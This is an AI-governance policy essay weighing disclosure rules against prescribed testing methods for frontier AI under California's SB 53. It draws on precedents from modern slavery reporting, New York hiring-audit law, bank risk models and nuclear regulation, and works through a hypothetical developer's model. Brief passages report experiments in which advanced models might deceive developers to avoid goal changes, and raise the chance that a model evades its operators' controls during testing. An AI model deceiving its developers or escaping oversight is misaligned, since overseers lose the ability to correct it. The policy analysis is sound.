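*Robertson* settles what the act requires, but it does not show whether the act protected the environment. Agencies have a reason to take the studies seriously, because opponents can sue over a poor one and delay the project until the agency improves it. SB 53 gives outsiders no such power over Larkfield, and a fine from the state would not delay Heron's launch.

Section 54 of Britain's Modern Slavery Act 2015 imposed a lighter duty on companies. A company with a turnover of at least £36 million must publish a yearly statement of what it has done to keep forced labour out of its business and supply chains. It may lawfully state that it has done nothing. If it publishes no statement, a minister can ask a court to order one, but the act sets no fine.

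The *Independent Review of the Modern Slavery Act 2015* (Field, Miller and Butler-Sloss, 2019) cited an estimate that about 40 per cent of the companies covered were not complying at all, and criticised others for treating the statement as a box-ticking exercise. Assessments of this kind are based on what companies write and cannot show whether forced labour fell, because nobody has a reliable count of forced labourers in each company's supply chain.

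This resembles the part of SB 53 that lets Larkfield simply state that it uses no outside evaluators. But SB 53 allows fines for large developers that publish nothing, so it should do better than the British rule at getting companies to publish documents. Britain's experience gives little reason to expect that the documents alone will change what companies do.

Governments neglect reporting duties too. In *The Abundance of Reports and Incapacity of States*, Ho, Karthik and colleagues (2026) estimated that California's agencies may never have filed about 30 per cent of the recurring reports that the law requires. Among the reports whose downloads they counted, yearly downloads ranged from five to tens of thousands, and the more expensive reports were not consistently downloaded more. One report took 3,500 staff hours and cost over $870,000. SB 53 adds more yearly reports to those California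 already requires.

### Employers who decide whether the law covers them

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 regulates software that scores or ranks people for hiring and promotion. An employer that uses such software must hire an independent auditor each year to compare its results by race and sex, and must publish the audit and notify applicants. The law took effect in July 2023 and sets no limit on how unequal the results may be.

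The audit requirement covers an employer only if the employer relies on the hiring software's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each described its hiring process.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students look for audits and notices as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Across 391 employers they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit, or about 5 per cent. The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the rates may differ for shops or warehouses. A year later, in early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues knew of only 44 public audit reports, which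 they collected for *Auditing the Audits* (2025).

The other 95 per cent did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no published audit might not use such software, might have decided that its software fell outside the definition, or might have paid for an audit and hidden it. Outsiders cannot tell which of these employers are breaking the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". When Wright and colleagues wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

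The results in the published audits also looked suspiciously good. American employment lawyers use a rule of thumb that a hiring process deserves scrutiny if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths that of the group selected most often. If software approved 50 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women, the ratio would be 0.7. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought many, if not most, of the tools on the market would fail this test. Several had clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

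Those clients had a good reason to keep quiet. Anyone who sues an employer for discrimination can use a bad audit as evidence, and complying with the city's law doesn't protect the employer from such a suit. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day for a violation, or $547,500 over a year, which may be much less than the cost of losing in court. Larkfield would face a similar choice. If it reported that Heron had helped volunteers plan to grow a pathogen, victims of a later attack could use the report against it, whereas SB 53's penalty for failing to publish is capped at $1 million per violation.

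Weak enforcement made it even less risky for companies to stay silent. In December 2025 Thomas DiNapoli, New York State's Comptroller, published an audit of the city department responsible for the law, covering July 2023 to June 2025. The department had found one case of possible non-compliance among 32 companies, and DiNapoli's staff found 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The auditors called enforcement "ineffective", as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) reported, and 75 per cent of their test calls to the city went to the wrong place.

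The department had the most trouble when employers disclosed nothing, according to the Comptroller's notice, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that the department has since promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations.

SB 53 avoids part of this problem because few companies train models with more than 10^26 operations, and whether one has done so is a matter of fact. But Larkfield still judges which dangers are "foreseeable and material". If its framework omits a danger, an outsider cannot tell whether Larkfield dismissed it or never thought of it.

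### Banks that measured their own risk

Banking regulators have long let banks choose their own method and then held them to a common limit. A bank must have enough capital, mostly shareholders' money, to absorb losses on its loans. To check that it does, it multiplies each loan by a risk weight, adds up the results and divides its capital by the total. A bank with £10 million of capital and £100 million of risk-weighted loans has a ratio of 10 per cent. Under international rules agreed in 2004, many large banks could estimate the risk weights with their own models.

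The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, through which national regulators agree these rules, later checked whether the models produced similar results. For its *Analysis of risk-weighted assets for credit risk in the banking book* (2013), 32 large banks assessed the same borrowers. They mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky each one was.

The differences could move a bank's ratio from 10 per cent to as little as 8 or as much as 12, although 22 of the 32 banks stayed within one percentage point. In the example above, the strictest bank would count the loans as £125 million and the most lenient as £83 million. A lenient bank could therefore lend considerably more with the same capital and report the same ratio.

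The committee attributed up to three-quarters of the variation in banks' average risk weights to real differences in what the banks held. Having every bank assess the same borrowers removed this explanation. The borrowers were governments, other banks and large companies, which seldom default, so the banks had few past losses to learn from.

Regulators let banks keep using their own models but limited them. In 2017 the committee set minimum values for some of the banks' estimates. It also stopped banks from using their own estimates of how much they would lose if another bank or a large company defaulted. It added an "output floor", under which a bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot be less than 72.5 per cent of what a standard formula gives. If the formula gives £100 million and the bank's own model gives £50 million, the bank must count £72.5 million.

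This case most resembles letting Larkfield and Marlow design their own tests. Banks have decades of lending records and still disagreed substantially about the risk of borrowers that rarely default. AI companies will probably disagree more about attacks that have never happened. An AI regulator could at least measure the disagreement by giving several developers the same model or test results and asking each to estimate the risk. The output floor would be harder to copy because it depends on a crude but widely accepted standard formula, which AI lacks.

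### When disclosure changed conduct

The chemical and mining laws concerned things that people could count. A plant manager, a neighbour or a state official could compare this year's pounds of solvent with last year's. A modern slavery statement need not contain any such number, so readers cannot easily tell whether a company has improved its conduct or just the writing in its statement.

Requiring companies to report numbers helps only if someone can check them. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* found that fees and penalties changed releases only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. Checking can also make honest companies look worse. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* found that better monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators could verify the figures. If reported AI incidents doubled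 after California's inspectors improved, that might therefore be a sign that the law was working well.

People also have to be able to act on the information. An investor can sell shares in a dangerous mine within minutes. An applicant in New York who finds a worrying audit can do little except apply elsewhere, because the employer usually has no duty to offer a human review instead. Most applicants would not even find an audit. Wright and colleagues' students often clicked through 17 or more pages of an employer's website without finding anything, and none of the audits they did find was clear enough to guide an applicant's decision.

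Company disclosures can take a long time to attract readers who use them. Graham, in *Disclosure Dilemmas*, points out that the American financial reporting laws of 1933 and 1934 did not at first standardise reports and left out railroads and banks. Over the following decades, investors, accountants and rating agencies came to depend on the reports and had an interest in improving them, and Congress strengthened the rules after successive crises. Graham warns that disclosure can take years or decades to make products safer. This precedent is discouraging for frontier AI, because models change within months and the first crisis might be the catastrophe the law was meant to prevent.

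Penalties were most useful for getting companies to publish bad results. Congress added no new fine for mines with poor safety records, yet injuries fell once investors could easily see the figures. New York's employers could withhold poor results at little risk, so applicants and investors had nothing to react to. A rule-writer with limited political support should therefore probably seek penalties for hiding results before penalties for having bad ones.

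### Harms too rare to count

The laws that measurably changed conduct dealt with frequent harms. Suppose an AI law halves the yearly chance that any one developer contributes to a mass-casualty attack, from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 4,000. With ten developers, the chance of ten years without such an attack would be about 95 per cent without the law and 98 per cent with it. The record would most likely be the same whether the law halved the risk or had no effect, so a study like Bennear's could not show whether it had worked.

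Nuclear power is a closer comparison in this respect. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Juraku and Sugawara on Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Nuclear governance there encouraged people to overlook "uncomfortable knowledge", and serious safety problems persisted while everyone complied with formal procedures. Kierans and colleagues think this contributed directly to the disaster. This is a single case, and warnings look clearer after an accident. But Japan's nuclear operators worked under far more detailed technical rules than any AI developer does, so companies can comply with a prescribed method, too, without fixing serious safety problems.

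Kierans and colleagues also describe readers who can act before a disaster. Decker and Rauhut, who studied incentives for nuclear security, found that insurers, credit-rating agencies and courts increasingly judge operators by how well they manage risk, not just by whether they meet the minimum rules. An insurer can raise a badly run plant's premium before anything goes wrong. But it has little reason to consider losses it will never have to pay, and American law caps the nuclear industry's liability at the insurance available. Damage from an AI catastrophe could likewise exceed what a developer or its insurers could cover.

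Regulators can also count events short of disaster, such as a stolen file, a skipped test or a safeguard that failed in use. These are more common than catastrophes, and inspectors can verify them, which they can rarely do with a company's estimate of risk. Under SB 53, regulators collect few of these events. Even a theft of Heron's weights counts as an incident only if someone is hurt, and officials would probably learn of a skipped test only if Larkfield or one of its employees told them.

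## Choosing between the two when tolerable risk is disputed

Legislators who regulated mine injuries and factory solvent emissions could take their goal for granted, because almost nobody wanted more of either. With frontier AI, people disagree about whether the danger is serious and how much of it to accept in exchange for the benefits. Supporters of disclosure rules treat this disagreement as a reason to require disclosure. Their argument is a good one for requiring disclosure first, but a much weaker one for never requiring anything more.

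### The argument from disagreement

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People disagree about how much risk from AI is tolerable, and nobody is likely to settle the matter soon.
2. People who disagree about this can still agree that companies should show how they assess and reduce the risk.
3. What companies publish will help legislators decide whether to write stricter rules, and which ones.
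4. Therefore, a legislature should require disclosure now and leave prescribed methods and limits on risk until it has that evidence.

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025) argues for disclosure while the risks are disputed. It says, "Views differ on whether and when AI models could pose catastrophic risks," and that publication could help policymakers determine whether further regulation is warranted. It also argues that rigid government standards would be counterproductive, because agreed safety standards might take months or years to develop while existing ways of evaluating models go out of date within months.

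Anthropic proposed more than disclosure. Each developer's framework would have to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, as well as harm from models acting autonomously in ways their developers did not intend. The developer would have to certify that it was following the framework, and lying about this would be illegal. Anthropic suggested applying the rules to developers above a threshold, such as about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. The proposal did not require any test or set a limit on risk.

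The proposal would have required little change from Anthropic. The company noted that it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already had similar frameworks, and that a law would stop developers from withdrawing them later. A company's support for a rule is poor evidence that the rule will change what the company does, though Anthropic's interest in the proposal doesn't make its argument wrong.

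There is good evidence that people who disagree about AI can agree on disclosure. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, disagreed about SB 1047. Weeks after the bill was vetoed, they co-wrote the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They wanted developers to reveal major new capabilities, publish the goals and principles they train models to follow, and publish their reasons for thinking a model safe. They also wanted legal protection for whistleblowers.

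Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* also cites the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who wants more transparency, and Gary Marcus, who is usually sceptical of AI safety concerns but told the US Senate that independent oversight was "vital". Oversight is not the same as publication, however, and the article acknowledges that experts disagree about what meaningful transparency requires.

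The premise that publication will produce useful evidence is less secure. Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan later argued, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), that regulation's main task, at least for now, may be to reduce uncertainty and disagreement about the risks. But a disclosure rule doesn't do this automatically. Shen, Liu and colleagues found, in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), that current policies on disclosing AI training data often fall short of their aims. The argument therefore supports a disclosure rule only if the rule requires more detail than Larkfield disclosed about Heron.

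### Agreement without a shared theory

Lawyers are familiar with the idea that people can agree on a law without agreeing on the reasons for it. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) argued that law is possible among people who disagree sharply about basic values because they reach "incompletely theorized agreements". For example, some people can support a law protecting endangered species because they feel an obligation to nature, others because species keep ecosystems stable, and others because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, added that when people disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular.

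People could likewise have different reasons for supporting a clause that requires Larkfield to publish the results of its pathogen test. A voter who shares Hubinger's estimate of the danger might want the results published as a warning, while one who shares LeCun's might expect them to calm people down. An investor might want to know what Larkfield could be sued for.

People can also agree on a general principle while disagreeing about how it applies. Sunstein observed that legislators have often set up regulatory agencies after agreeing only that regulation should be "reasonable" or provide "a margin of safety", leaving the agencies to decide what that means. Under SB 53, by contrast, employees of the regulated company are the first to decide which risks are "foreseeable and material".

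Sunstein's idea can support a prescribed method as well as disclosure. Another of his examples is a highly prescriptive rule, a speed limit of 60 miles per hour, which people can accept without sharing a theory of punishment. Similarly, if voters agreed for different reasons that a model should fail 300 attempts to seize a water utility's pumps before release, their agreement would support a rule requiring that test. The case for disclosure therefore also depends on specialists not yet having agreed on such a test, and the case for waiting to prescribe one weakens as they come to agree.

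### The company decides for everyone exposed

Opponents can object that if the legislature sets no limit on risk, the company's own limit applies to everybody. If Larkfield accepts a 1 in 2,000 yearly chance that Heron will contribute to a mass-casualty attack, the people living near the target have to accept it too. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, call this kind of problem a "democratic deficit". They argue that how to weigh innovation against people's health and safety is a question of values, and that the people who decide it should answer to citizens. Clark works at Anthropic, so the complaint comes from inside the industry as well as from its critics.

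Supporters of disclosure can reply that companies already make this decision, mostly in private, and that publication at least lets others see and criticise it. Ball and Kokotajlo, in their Foundation for American Innovation article, argued that democratic deliberation is "simply impossible" if the public has no idea what companies are building.

This reply is good only for a limited time, because people who can read about a danger but cannot avoid it have not consented to it and will eventually want a say. It also depends on companies publishing the limit they use, which few do in measurable terms. A legislature that relies on this reply should therefore require each developer to state its acceptance criterion.

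Hadfield and Clark propose that governments set the outcome they want and require companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators, who would compete to find good ways to achieve it. Elected representatives would then make the value judgement, and specialists would do the technical work. But the government would still have to state an outcome, which legislators have failed to agree on for AI. Hadfield and Clark would let it state a principle, such as a "reasonably low" rate of accidents in self-driving cars. For catastrophic AI risk, a phrase like that would leave the hardest judgement to the private regulators.

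### Evidence that arrives too late

Legislators need time to write better rules from what companies disclose, and they will have waited too long if the first clear evidence of danger is a catastrophe.

The risk of waiting before prescribing a method depends on the estimates in dispute. If Hubinger's 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade is spread evenly, a three-year wait carries a risk of about 3 per cent. On LeCun's estimate, the risk is at most 0.01 per cent. "Disclosure for now" can therefore sound like a neutral compromise even though it requires almost no concession from people who accept the lower estimate and leaves the others living with the danger they fear most.

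The 3 per cent figure overstates the risk added by waiting for a stricter law, because Hubinger considers existing models low-risk and such a law would remove only part of the danger. But even if it removed just a tenth, waiting three years would add 0.3 percentage points to each person's risk of death. That is ten times the limit that Britain's HSE suggests for a member of the public over the same period.

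One remedy is to require earlier disclosure. Ball and Kokotajlo proposed that the public be told when a developer first observes a major new capability, as measured by the developer's own safety plan. A government body could publish the news without naming the company. If Larkfield discovered in February that Heron could help grow a dangerous pathogen, people would learn of it then instead of at the release in October.

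Eight months' notice is useful only if somebody can act on it. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a regulator that can. The regulator decides whether a developer may release an algorithm immediately or must first test it in a restricted setting, called a sandbox. It then uses the test results to approve the release or withdraw the algorithm. In the model, this policy achieves the best outcome for society, while a tax on the expected harm does not, because people hold different beliefs about the risk and the regulator cannot observe what developers expect.

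The model supports gathering evidence before setting the final rule, but the regulator in it can stop a release, which California's cannot do under SB 53. The approach also requires the trial to be safe, which is doubtful if the danger is that Heron might evade its operators' controls during testing. A legislature could give an agency a limited power in advance, with a clause such as: "If a developer reports that a model has crossed its biological threshold, the agency may delay release by up to 90 days." Legislators could support this clause without agreeing on how much risk is tolerable, because it would only give them time to decide.

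### Agreement that hides the dispute

*Bridging the Gap* (2021) applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy, proposing that researchers who worry about AI's present harms and those who worry about its long-term dangers cooperate on policies both want, such as norms for publishing research that criminals could misuse. It also warned that such agreements can be brittle, because nobody has worked out their limits, and that they can end a debate that might have led both groups to a better policy.

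Suppose two senators vote for a law requiring Larkfield to check that its safeguards are "adequate". One takes this to mean a yearly risk below 1 in 50,000, the other below 1 in 1,000. They discover that they disagree when Larkfield estimates Heron's risk at 1 in 10,000. By then Heron may be on sale, with thousands of businesses relying on it, and the stricter senator will find it much harder to win the argument.

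*Bridging the Gap* describes agreement on a vague principle as the worst of both worlds, because it discourages people from discussing their differences and produces no clear action. The paper recommends tying the agreement to a concrete policy. A disclosure rule can do this and also bring the dispute into the open. If Larkfield had to publish that it tolerates a risk of 1 in 2,000 and Marlow that it tolerates 1 in 50,000, the senators would have specific numbers to argue about. They could also give the law an expiry date so that the legislature had to return to the question. SB 53 exposes less of the dispute than it could, because it requires capability thresholds rather than limits on risk.

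### Method rules also set a tolerance

Prescribing a method does not avoid the dispute over tolerable risk, because someone has to choose the method's numbers. Hadfield and Clark give the example of Canada's safety test for soft toys, in which testers hold a flame to the toy's outer fabric. The toy fails if the fabric ignites within one second and the flame travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. Setting that seven-second limit meant deciding how much danger to a child was acceptable.

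The water-utility rule for Heron contains several such choices. It requires 95 per cent confidence that the model succeeds in fewer than 1 per cent of attempts. The table shows the effect of choosing a different confidence level and allowing no successes.

| Confidence required | Failed attempts needed | Chance of passing a model with a true success rate of 1 per cent | Chance of failing a model with a true success rate of 0.5 per cent |
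|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 230 | 10 per cent | 68 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 299 | 5 per cent | 78 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 459 | 1 per cent | 90 per cent |

A drafter who mainly fears an attack will prefer 99 per cent, while one who mainly fears holding back useful models will prefer 90. Drafters can use statistics to work out what each choice implies, but not to decide which mistake is worse.

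The risk implied by the 1 per cent limit also depends on how many people attempt an attack, as it does with a capability threshold. A drafter who sets this limit without estimating the number of attackers has accepted a risk without knowing how large it is.

One clear advantage of a method rule is that officials, instead of the company, decide how much risk is tolerable. But they may still bury that decision in a technical schedule that few voters or legislators will read. To prevent this, the drafter could state beside each limit the intended level of risk and the assumed number of attackers. Officials would then know to revise the limit if attacks became more common.

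### Matching the rule to the disagreement

When people disagree about which harms count, a legislature does best to list the harms that companies' disclosures must address. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, found little consensus on which harms AI regulation should address. Under a disclosure rule with no list, Larkfield could ignore sixty scattered deaths from bad medical advice. A method rule would cover them only if a suitable test already existed. A list would make Larkfield explain how it assesses each harm, or admit that it doesn't. Legislators could add a harm to the list without first agreeing on how likely or how serious it is. Anthropic's proposal took this approach with weapons and autonomous models.

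The case for disclosure is strongest when people disagree about how likely harm is, because evidence can change their minds. The pathogen test might persuade a sceptic that Heron helps biology graduates, but it would not show how many graduates want to attack anyone.

Loss of control is a harder case. An interviewer for 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, suggested to Ball that people's views on AI governance often depend most on how plausible they find this danger. Ball thinks it fairly unlikely that a superintelligence would become humanity's enemy. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention early experiments suggesting that advanced models might deceive their developers to avoid having their goals changed, but note that people dispute whether models would do this outside the laboratory. More results like these might persuade neither side. It would help more if sceptics and those who are worried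 agreed beforehand on a test whose result would change their minds. A regulator could then require every developer to run the test and publish the result, without setting a pass mark.

When people disagree about how much risk the benefits justify, that is a reason for the legislature to set the limit. Publication would show how Larkfield weighed a new medicine against a new weapon, but published results cannot establish the right balance. An outcome rule would state the limit most openly, but where officials cannot measure the outcome, the closest substitute is a method rule with a pass mark. A legislator who thinks the pass mark is too strict or too lenient can propose another and put it to a vote.

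If people mainly dispute who should decide, pure disclosure is the worst choice, because it leaves the decision with the company. A method rule is better only if accountable officials choose its numbers. Hadfield and Clark point out that the EU's AI Act relies on private standards bodies for technical detail and presumes that a company complies if it follows their standards. If Larkfield's engineers helped write the test that Larkfield had to pass, the industry would still decide how much risk the public bears.

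### What the regulator needs to know

Even if legislators agreed on a limit, they would still have to decide who should work out how to meet it. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares specific rules, such as a 70 mph speed limit, with principles, such as "drive at a reasonable speed". A principle requires more than disclosure, because a driver who admitted to driving at an unreasonable speed would still have broken it.

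They suggest that policymakers write specific rules only where they understand the risk and know what behaviour would reduce it. Specific rules also suit cases where companies need legal certainty. To decide who should write the details, policymakers should ask who has the expertise, who can update the requirement quickly, whose interests match the public's, and whether anyone can oversee whoever writes them.

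By these standards, regulators are poorly placed to prescribe AI tests. Schuett and colleagues argue that the best way to draw out a model's abilities can differ considerably between models, and that a developer's staff know which techniques work on its models. But they also think judging a company's practice is much easier than designing one. An official who could not have designed Larkfield's pathogen test might still notice that eight hours was too short.

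Large differences between companies also make a single method less suitable. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare medicines with banking. A medicine already on the market rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its maker does later, so American law regulates medicines product by product. A failure in a bank's internal processes can suddenly make a safe product risky, so the law largely regulates banks as institutions. They argue that frontier developers resemble banks, since a compromised model could help build, update or monitor others. A test of Heron alone would miss that danger, but a rule on how Larkfield manages its risks could cover it.

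Companies also differ in how careful they are, which supports the opposite conclusion. When companies can choose their own method, careful ones can do better than any official would have required, but careless ones can fall short of that.

If risk assessment methods are changing quickly, that is a reason to let companies choose their own, unless officials can keep up. Legislation usually takes longest to amend, according to Schuett and colleagues, and voluntary standards can be slow too if many parties have to agree. Agencies can change their own rules more quickly in some countries than in others. A legislature that wants to prescribe the method should therefore usually put the duty in the statute and let an agency set the numbers.

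Schuett and colleagues concluded that governments could already write specific rules about what companies must report, but should keep requirements on evaluation methods abstract for now. Besides reporting, developers would have to keep risk at an acceptable level, under close supervision by regulators who could correct poor practices and might work permanently in the developers' offices. The rules would probably become more specific as best practices emerged and regulators gained expertise.

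They acknowledged that this advice depends on contestable assumptions, including that regulators will soon be able to judge companies' practices. They were also unsure what developers' poor incentives imply, because such companies might interpret a principle to suit themselves but might also look for loopholes in a specific rule.

From the 1990s, American nuclear regulators shifted from detailed rules towards principles, because the rules had failed to prevent accidents such as Three Mile Island and many people found them too burdensome. But nuclear regulators began with more expertise than the industry, because the military had developed the technology. AI regulators begin by knowing less than the companies they regulate, so they have more reason to move in the opposite direction, starting with principles and adding specific rules as they learn.

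### A worked example: when a prescribed test does better

The figures here are invented. Suppose every developer is either careful or lenient, and everyone agrees which models are unsafe. A prescribed test catches 80 per cent of unsafe models when it is new, but only 50 per cent once it is out of date. When companies choose their own tests, careful ones catch 90 per cent of their unsafe models and lenient ones catch 40 per cent.

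If a fraction *c* of companies are careful, and all companies produce unsafe models equally often, the companies' own tests catch 40 + 50*c* per cent of unsafe models overall. This equals the new prescribed test's 80 per cent when *c* is 0.8 and the stale test's 50 per cent when *c* is 0.2.

| Careful companies | Caught by companies' own tests | Better choice if the prescribed test is new | Better choice if it is stale |
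|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 45 per cent | Prescribed test | Prescribed test |
| 20 per cent | 50 per cent | Prescribed test | Equal |
| 50 per cent | 65 per cent | Prescribed test | Own tests |
| 80 per cent | 80 per cent | Equal | Own tests |
| 90 per cent | 85 per cent | Own tests | Own tests |

For most plausible mixtures of companies, the better choice depends on how often officials replace the prescribed test. Suppose its catch rate falls steadily from 80 to 50 per cent over a year and then stays there. If officials replace it every year, its catch rate averages 65 per cent, and companies' own tests do better only if more than 50 per cent of companies are careful. Replacing it every six months raises the average to 72.5 per cent and the threshold to 65 per cent. Replacing it every two years lowers the average to 57.5 per cent and the threshold to 35 per cent. A regulator that cannot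 update its tests quickly therefore has a much weaker case for prescribing them.

The calculation overstates how well companies' own tests work if lenient companies also build more dangerous models. Suppose 5 per cent of careful companies' models are unsafe, compared with 20 per cent of lenient companies' models. If 80 out of 100 companies are careful and each company makes one model, careful and lenient companies produce four unsafe models each. The companies' own tests then catch 65 per cent of unsafe models, instead of 80 per cent. The share of companies that must be careful for their own tests to match a prescribed test rises to 94 per cent if the prescribed test is new and 50 per cent if it is stale.

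There are also few companies, between five and ten in the United States according to Ball and Ramakrishnan. If four out of five companies were careful and one of those four became lenient, the careful share would fall from 80 to 60 per cent. In the original example, this would reduce the catch rate of companies' own tests from 80 to 70 per cent.

In this example, publishing the tests does not itself improve them, so disclosure reduces risk only if criticism, competition or embarrassment makes lenient companies careful. For every additional 10% of companies that become careful, the catch rate rises by five percentage points.

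The least realistic assumption is that everyone agrees which models are unsafe. A lenient company might recognise the danger in seven out of ten unsafe models but stop only four, releasing the other three because it tolerates more risk than the regulator does. Only a limit on risk would prevent those three releases, since better tests would not change the company's tolerance. Requiring the company to publish both its results and its acceptance criterion would at least show whether the problem was poor testing or a high tolerance for risk.

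### Telling careful companies from lenient ones

A regulator using these calculations would have to know which companies are careful. In *The Economics of Regulating AI*, the Harvard economist Roland Fryer calls this general problem asymmetric information. A regulator often cannot observe a company's true costs, motives or daily conduct, and the company behaves strategically because it knows this.

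A uniform disclosure rule can reveal little. If every developer has to answer the same general questions, a lenient one can easily copy a careful one's wording. Either kind of company could have published Larkfield's thin disclosure. To tell them apart, a regulator needs to ask for something that a careful company can provide much more easily than a lenient one.

Economists often solve such problems by offering companies a choice. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer may run the prescribed test or use its own. If it uses its own, outside examiners look for dangerous abilities that it missed, and it pays $50 million if they find one. Using its own tests saves any developer $10 million in delay. Examiners would find a missed ability at a careful company 2 per cent of the time and at a lenient one 40 per cent of the time.

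The careful company expects to pay $1 million in fines to save $10 million, so it uses its own tests. The lenient company expects to pay $20 million in fines, so it runs the prescribed test. In the simpler case, where half the companies are careful and all produce unsafe models equally often, offering both options catches 85 per cent of unsafe models when the prescribed test is new and 70 per cent when it is stale, which is better than requiring either approach from everyone. Officials can also see from the companies' choices which ones trust their own testing.

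The fine must exceed $25 million to deter the lenient company from using its own tests, since 40 per cent of $25 million is the $10 million that the company would save. A fine above $500 million would deter the careful company too. With a fine of $1 million, the most that SB 53 allows per violation, the lenient company would expect to pay only $400,000. Both companies would therefore use their own tests, and officials would learn nothing from the choice.

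What the fine punishes also affects how hard companies look for dangers. Fryer reports working with companies that abandoned hiring algorithms because of legal exposure, although the algorithms had produced more meritocratic results than human judgement alone. This is an anecdote, but AI developers could react to legal risk in the same way, by dropping tests that might reveal dangers. In the example, Larkfield pays for dangers it missed but not for dangers it reported, so it has a reason to look harder.

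Regulators cannot use a choice of this kind to identify a lenient company that sincerely believes it is careful. If Larkfield thought examiners had a 2 per cent chance of finding something when the true figure was 40 per cent, it would choose its own tests. The examiners would therefore have to do their work before Heron's release, because a fine afterwards could not undo an attack.

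## Judging what AI companies have disclosed

An outside examiner can test Heron for dangers that Larkfield missed. Customers, journalists and most legislators have only the company's safety framework and system cards. They can still learn a good deal by following one risk at a time from the framework to the system card.

### Following one risk through the documents

A reader can judge a company's disclosure by choosing one danger, such as help with biological weapons, and looking for seven items. For each item, the reader can copy the company's own words, or write "not stated" if there are none. This helps the reader avoid the temptation to fill a gap with whatever a sensible company would have done.

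| Item | What to look for | What its absence may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | A specific harm and a way the model could contribute to it | The company dismissed the danger or never thought of it |
| Threshold | The ability or score that calls for more safeguards | The company can decide after the test what counts as dangerous |
| Test | The tasks, attempts, time allowed, safeguards and model version | A low score could reflect a safe model or an easy test |
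| Result | A score and its uncertainty | The company did not run the test, or disliked the answer |
| Decision | What the company did because of the result | Crossing the threshold changes nothing |
| Residual risk | The danger left with safeguards on, and why the company accepts it | Nobody checked that the safeguards work |
| Person accountable | A named post with the power to stop a release | Commercial managers can overrule the safety staff |

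A gap doesn't prove that Larkfield skipped the work. The company may have left it out of the report, put it in another document, or redacted it. But SB 53 requires companies to describe their redactions as far as secrecy allows, so a gap without that description is harder to excuse.

Even Larkfield's informative disclosure about Heron has gaps. It gives the risk, the 15-point threshold, the test, the result and the decision to release, but not the residual risk. The volunteers used Heron with its safeguards off, and Larkfield never reports how much help a user can get with them on. A reader should ask for a second test, on the final version of Heron with its safeguards on. Larkfield also mentions a safety committee but doesn't identify anyone accountable for its decision.

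The verbs in a company's commitments also matter. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for their most important actions, including pausing development. If Larkfield says it "may" delay a release when Heron crosses a threshold, it keeps that commitment whether or not it delays.

Readers should also compare each reported score with the limit in the company's framework. xAI published a limit of 50 per cent on one measure of dishonesty and a week later announced a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent, as the blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* pointed out.

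The last thing to check is when the test took place. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade companies' safety practices, found that only OpenAI had disclosed how its external testing related to internal use. OpenAI acknowledged that the testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. A good result published at launch therefore doesn't show that the company knew the model was safe when its own staff began using it.

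### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025. According to Anthropic's announcement, the framework covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It sorts models' abilities into tiers and describes how the company protects model weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, as a separate voluntary policy.

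Readers need both documents and need to know which one contains each promise, because SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes under the act, while Anthropic describes the older policy as voluntary and says it may differ from legal requirements. Stelling and colleagues had both available and scored the voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive.

For biological weapons, the risk is clear and the threshold fairly specific. In the May 2025 version of its voluntary policy, which METR quotes, Anthropic asked whether a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use such weapons. This threshold identifies the attacker and the task, but not how much help counts as significant. A model that crosses it needs stronger safeguards, intended to reduce the risk to "acceptable levels". Anthropic gives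 no number for those levels either, and in 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers were still asking it to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones.

Anthropic reports its tests in system cards. METR describes three tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model: trials of how much it helped novices, a test of whether it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and a public set of biology questions. The novice trials resemble Larkfield's pathogen test. According to the Future of Life Institute, no company had run novice trials on the flagship models in its index by June 2026.

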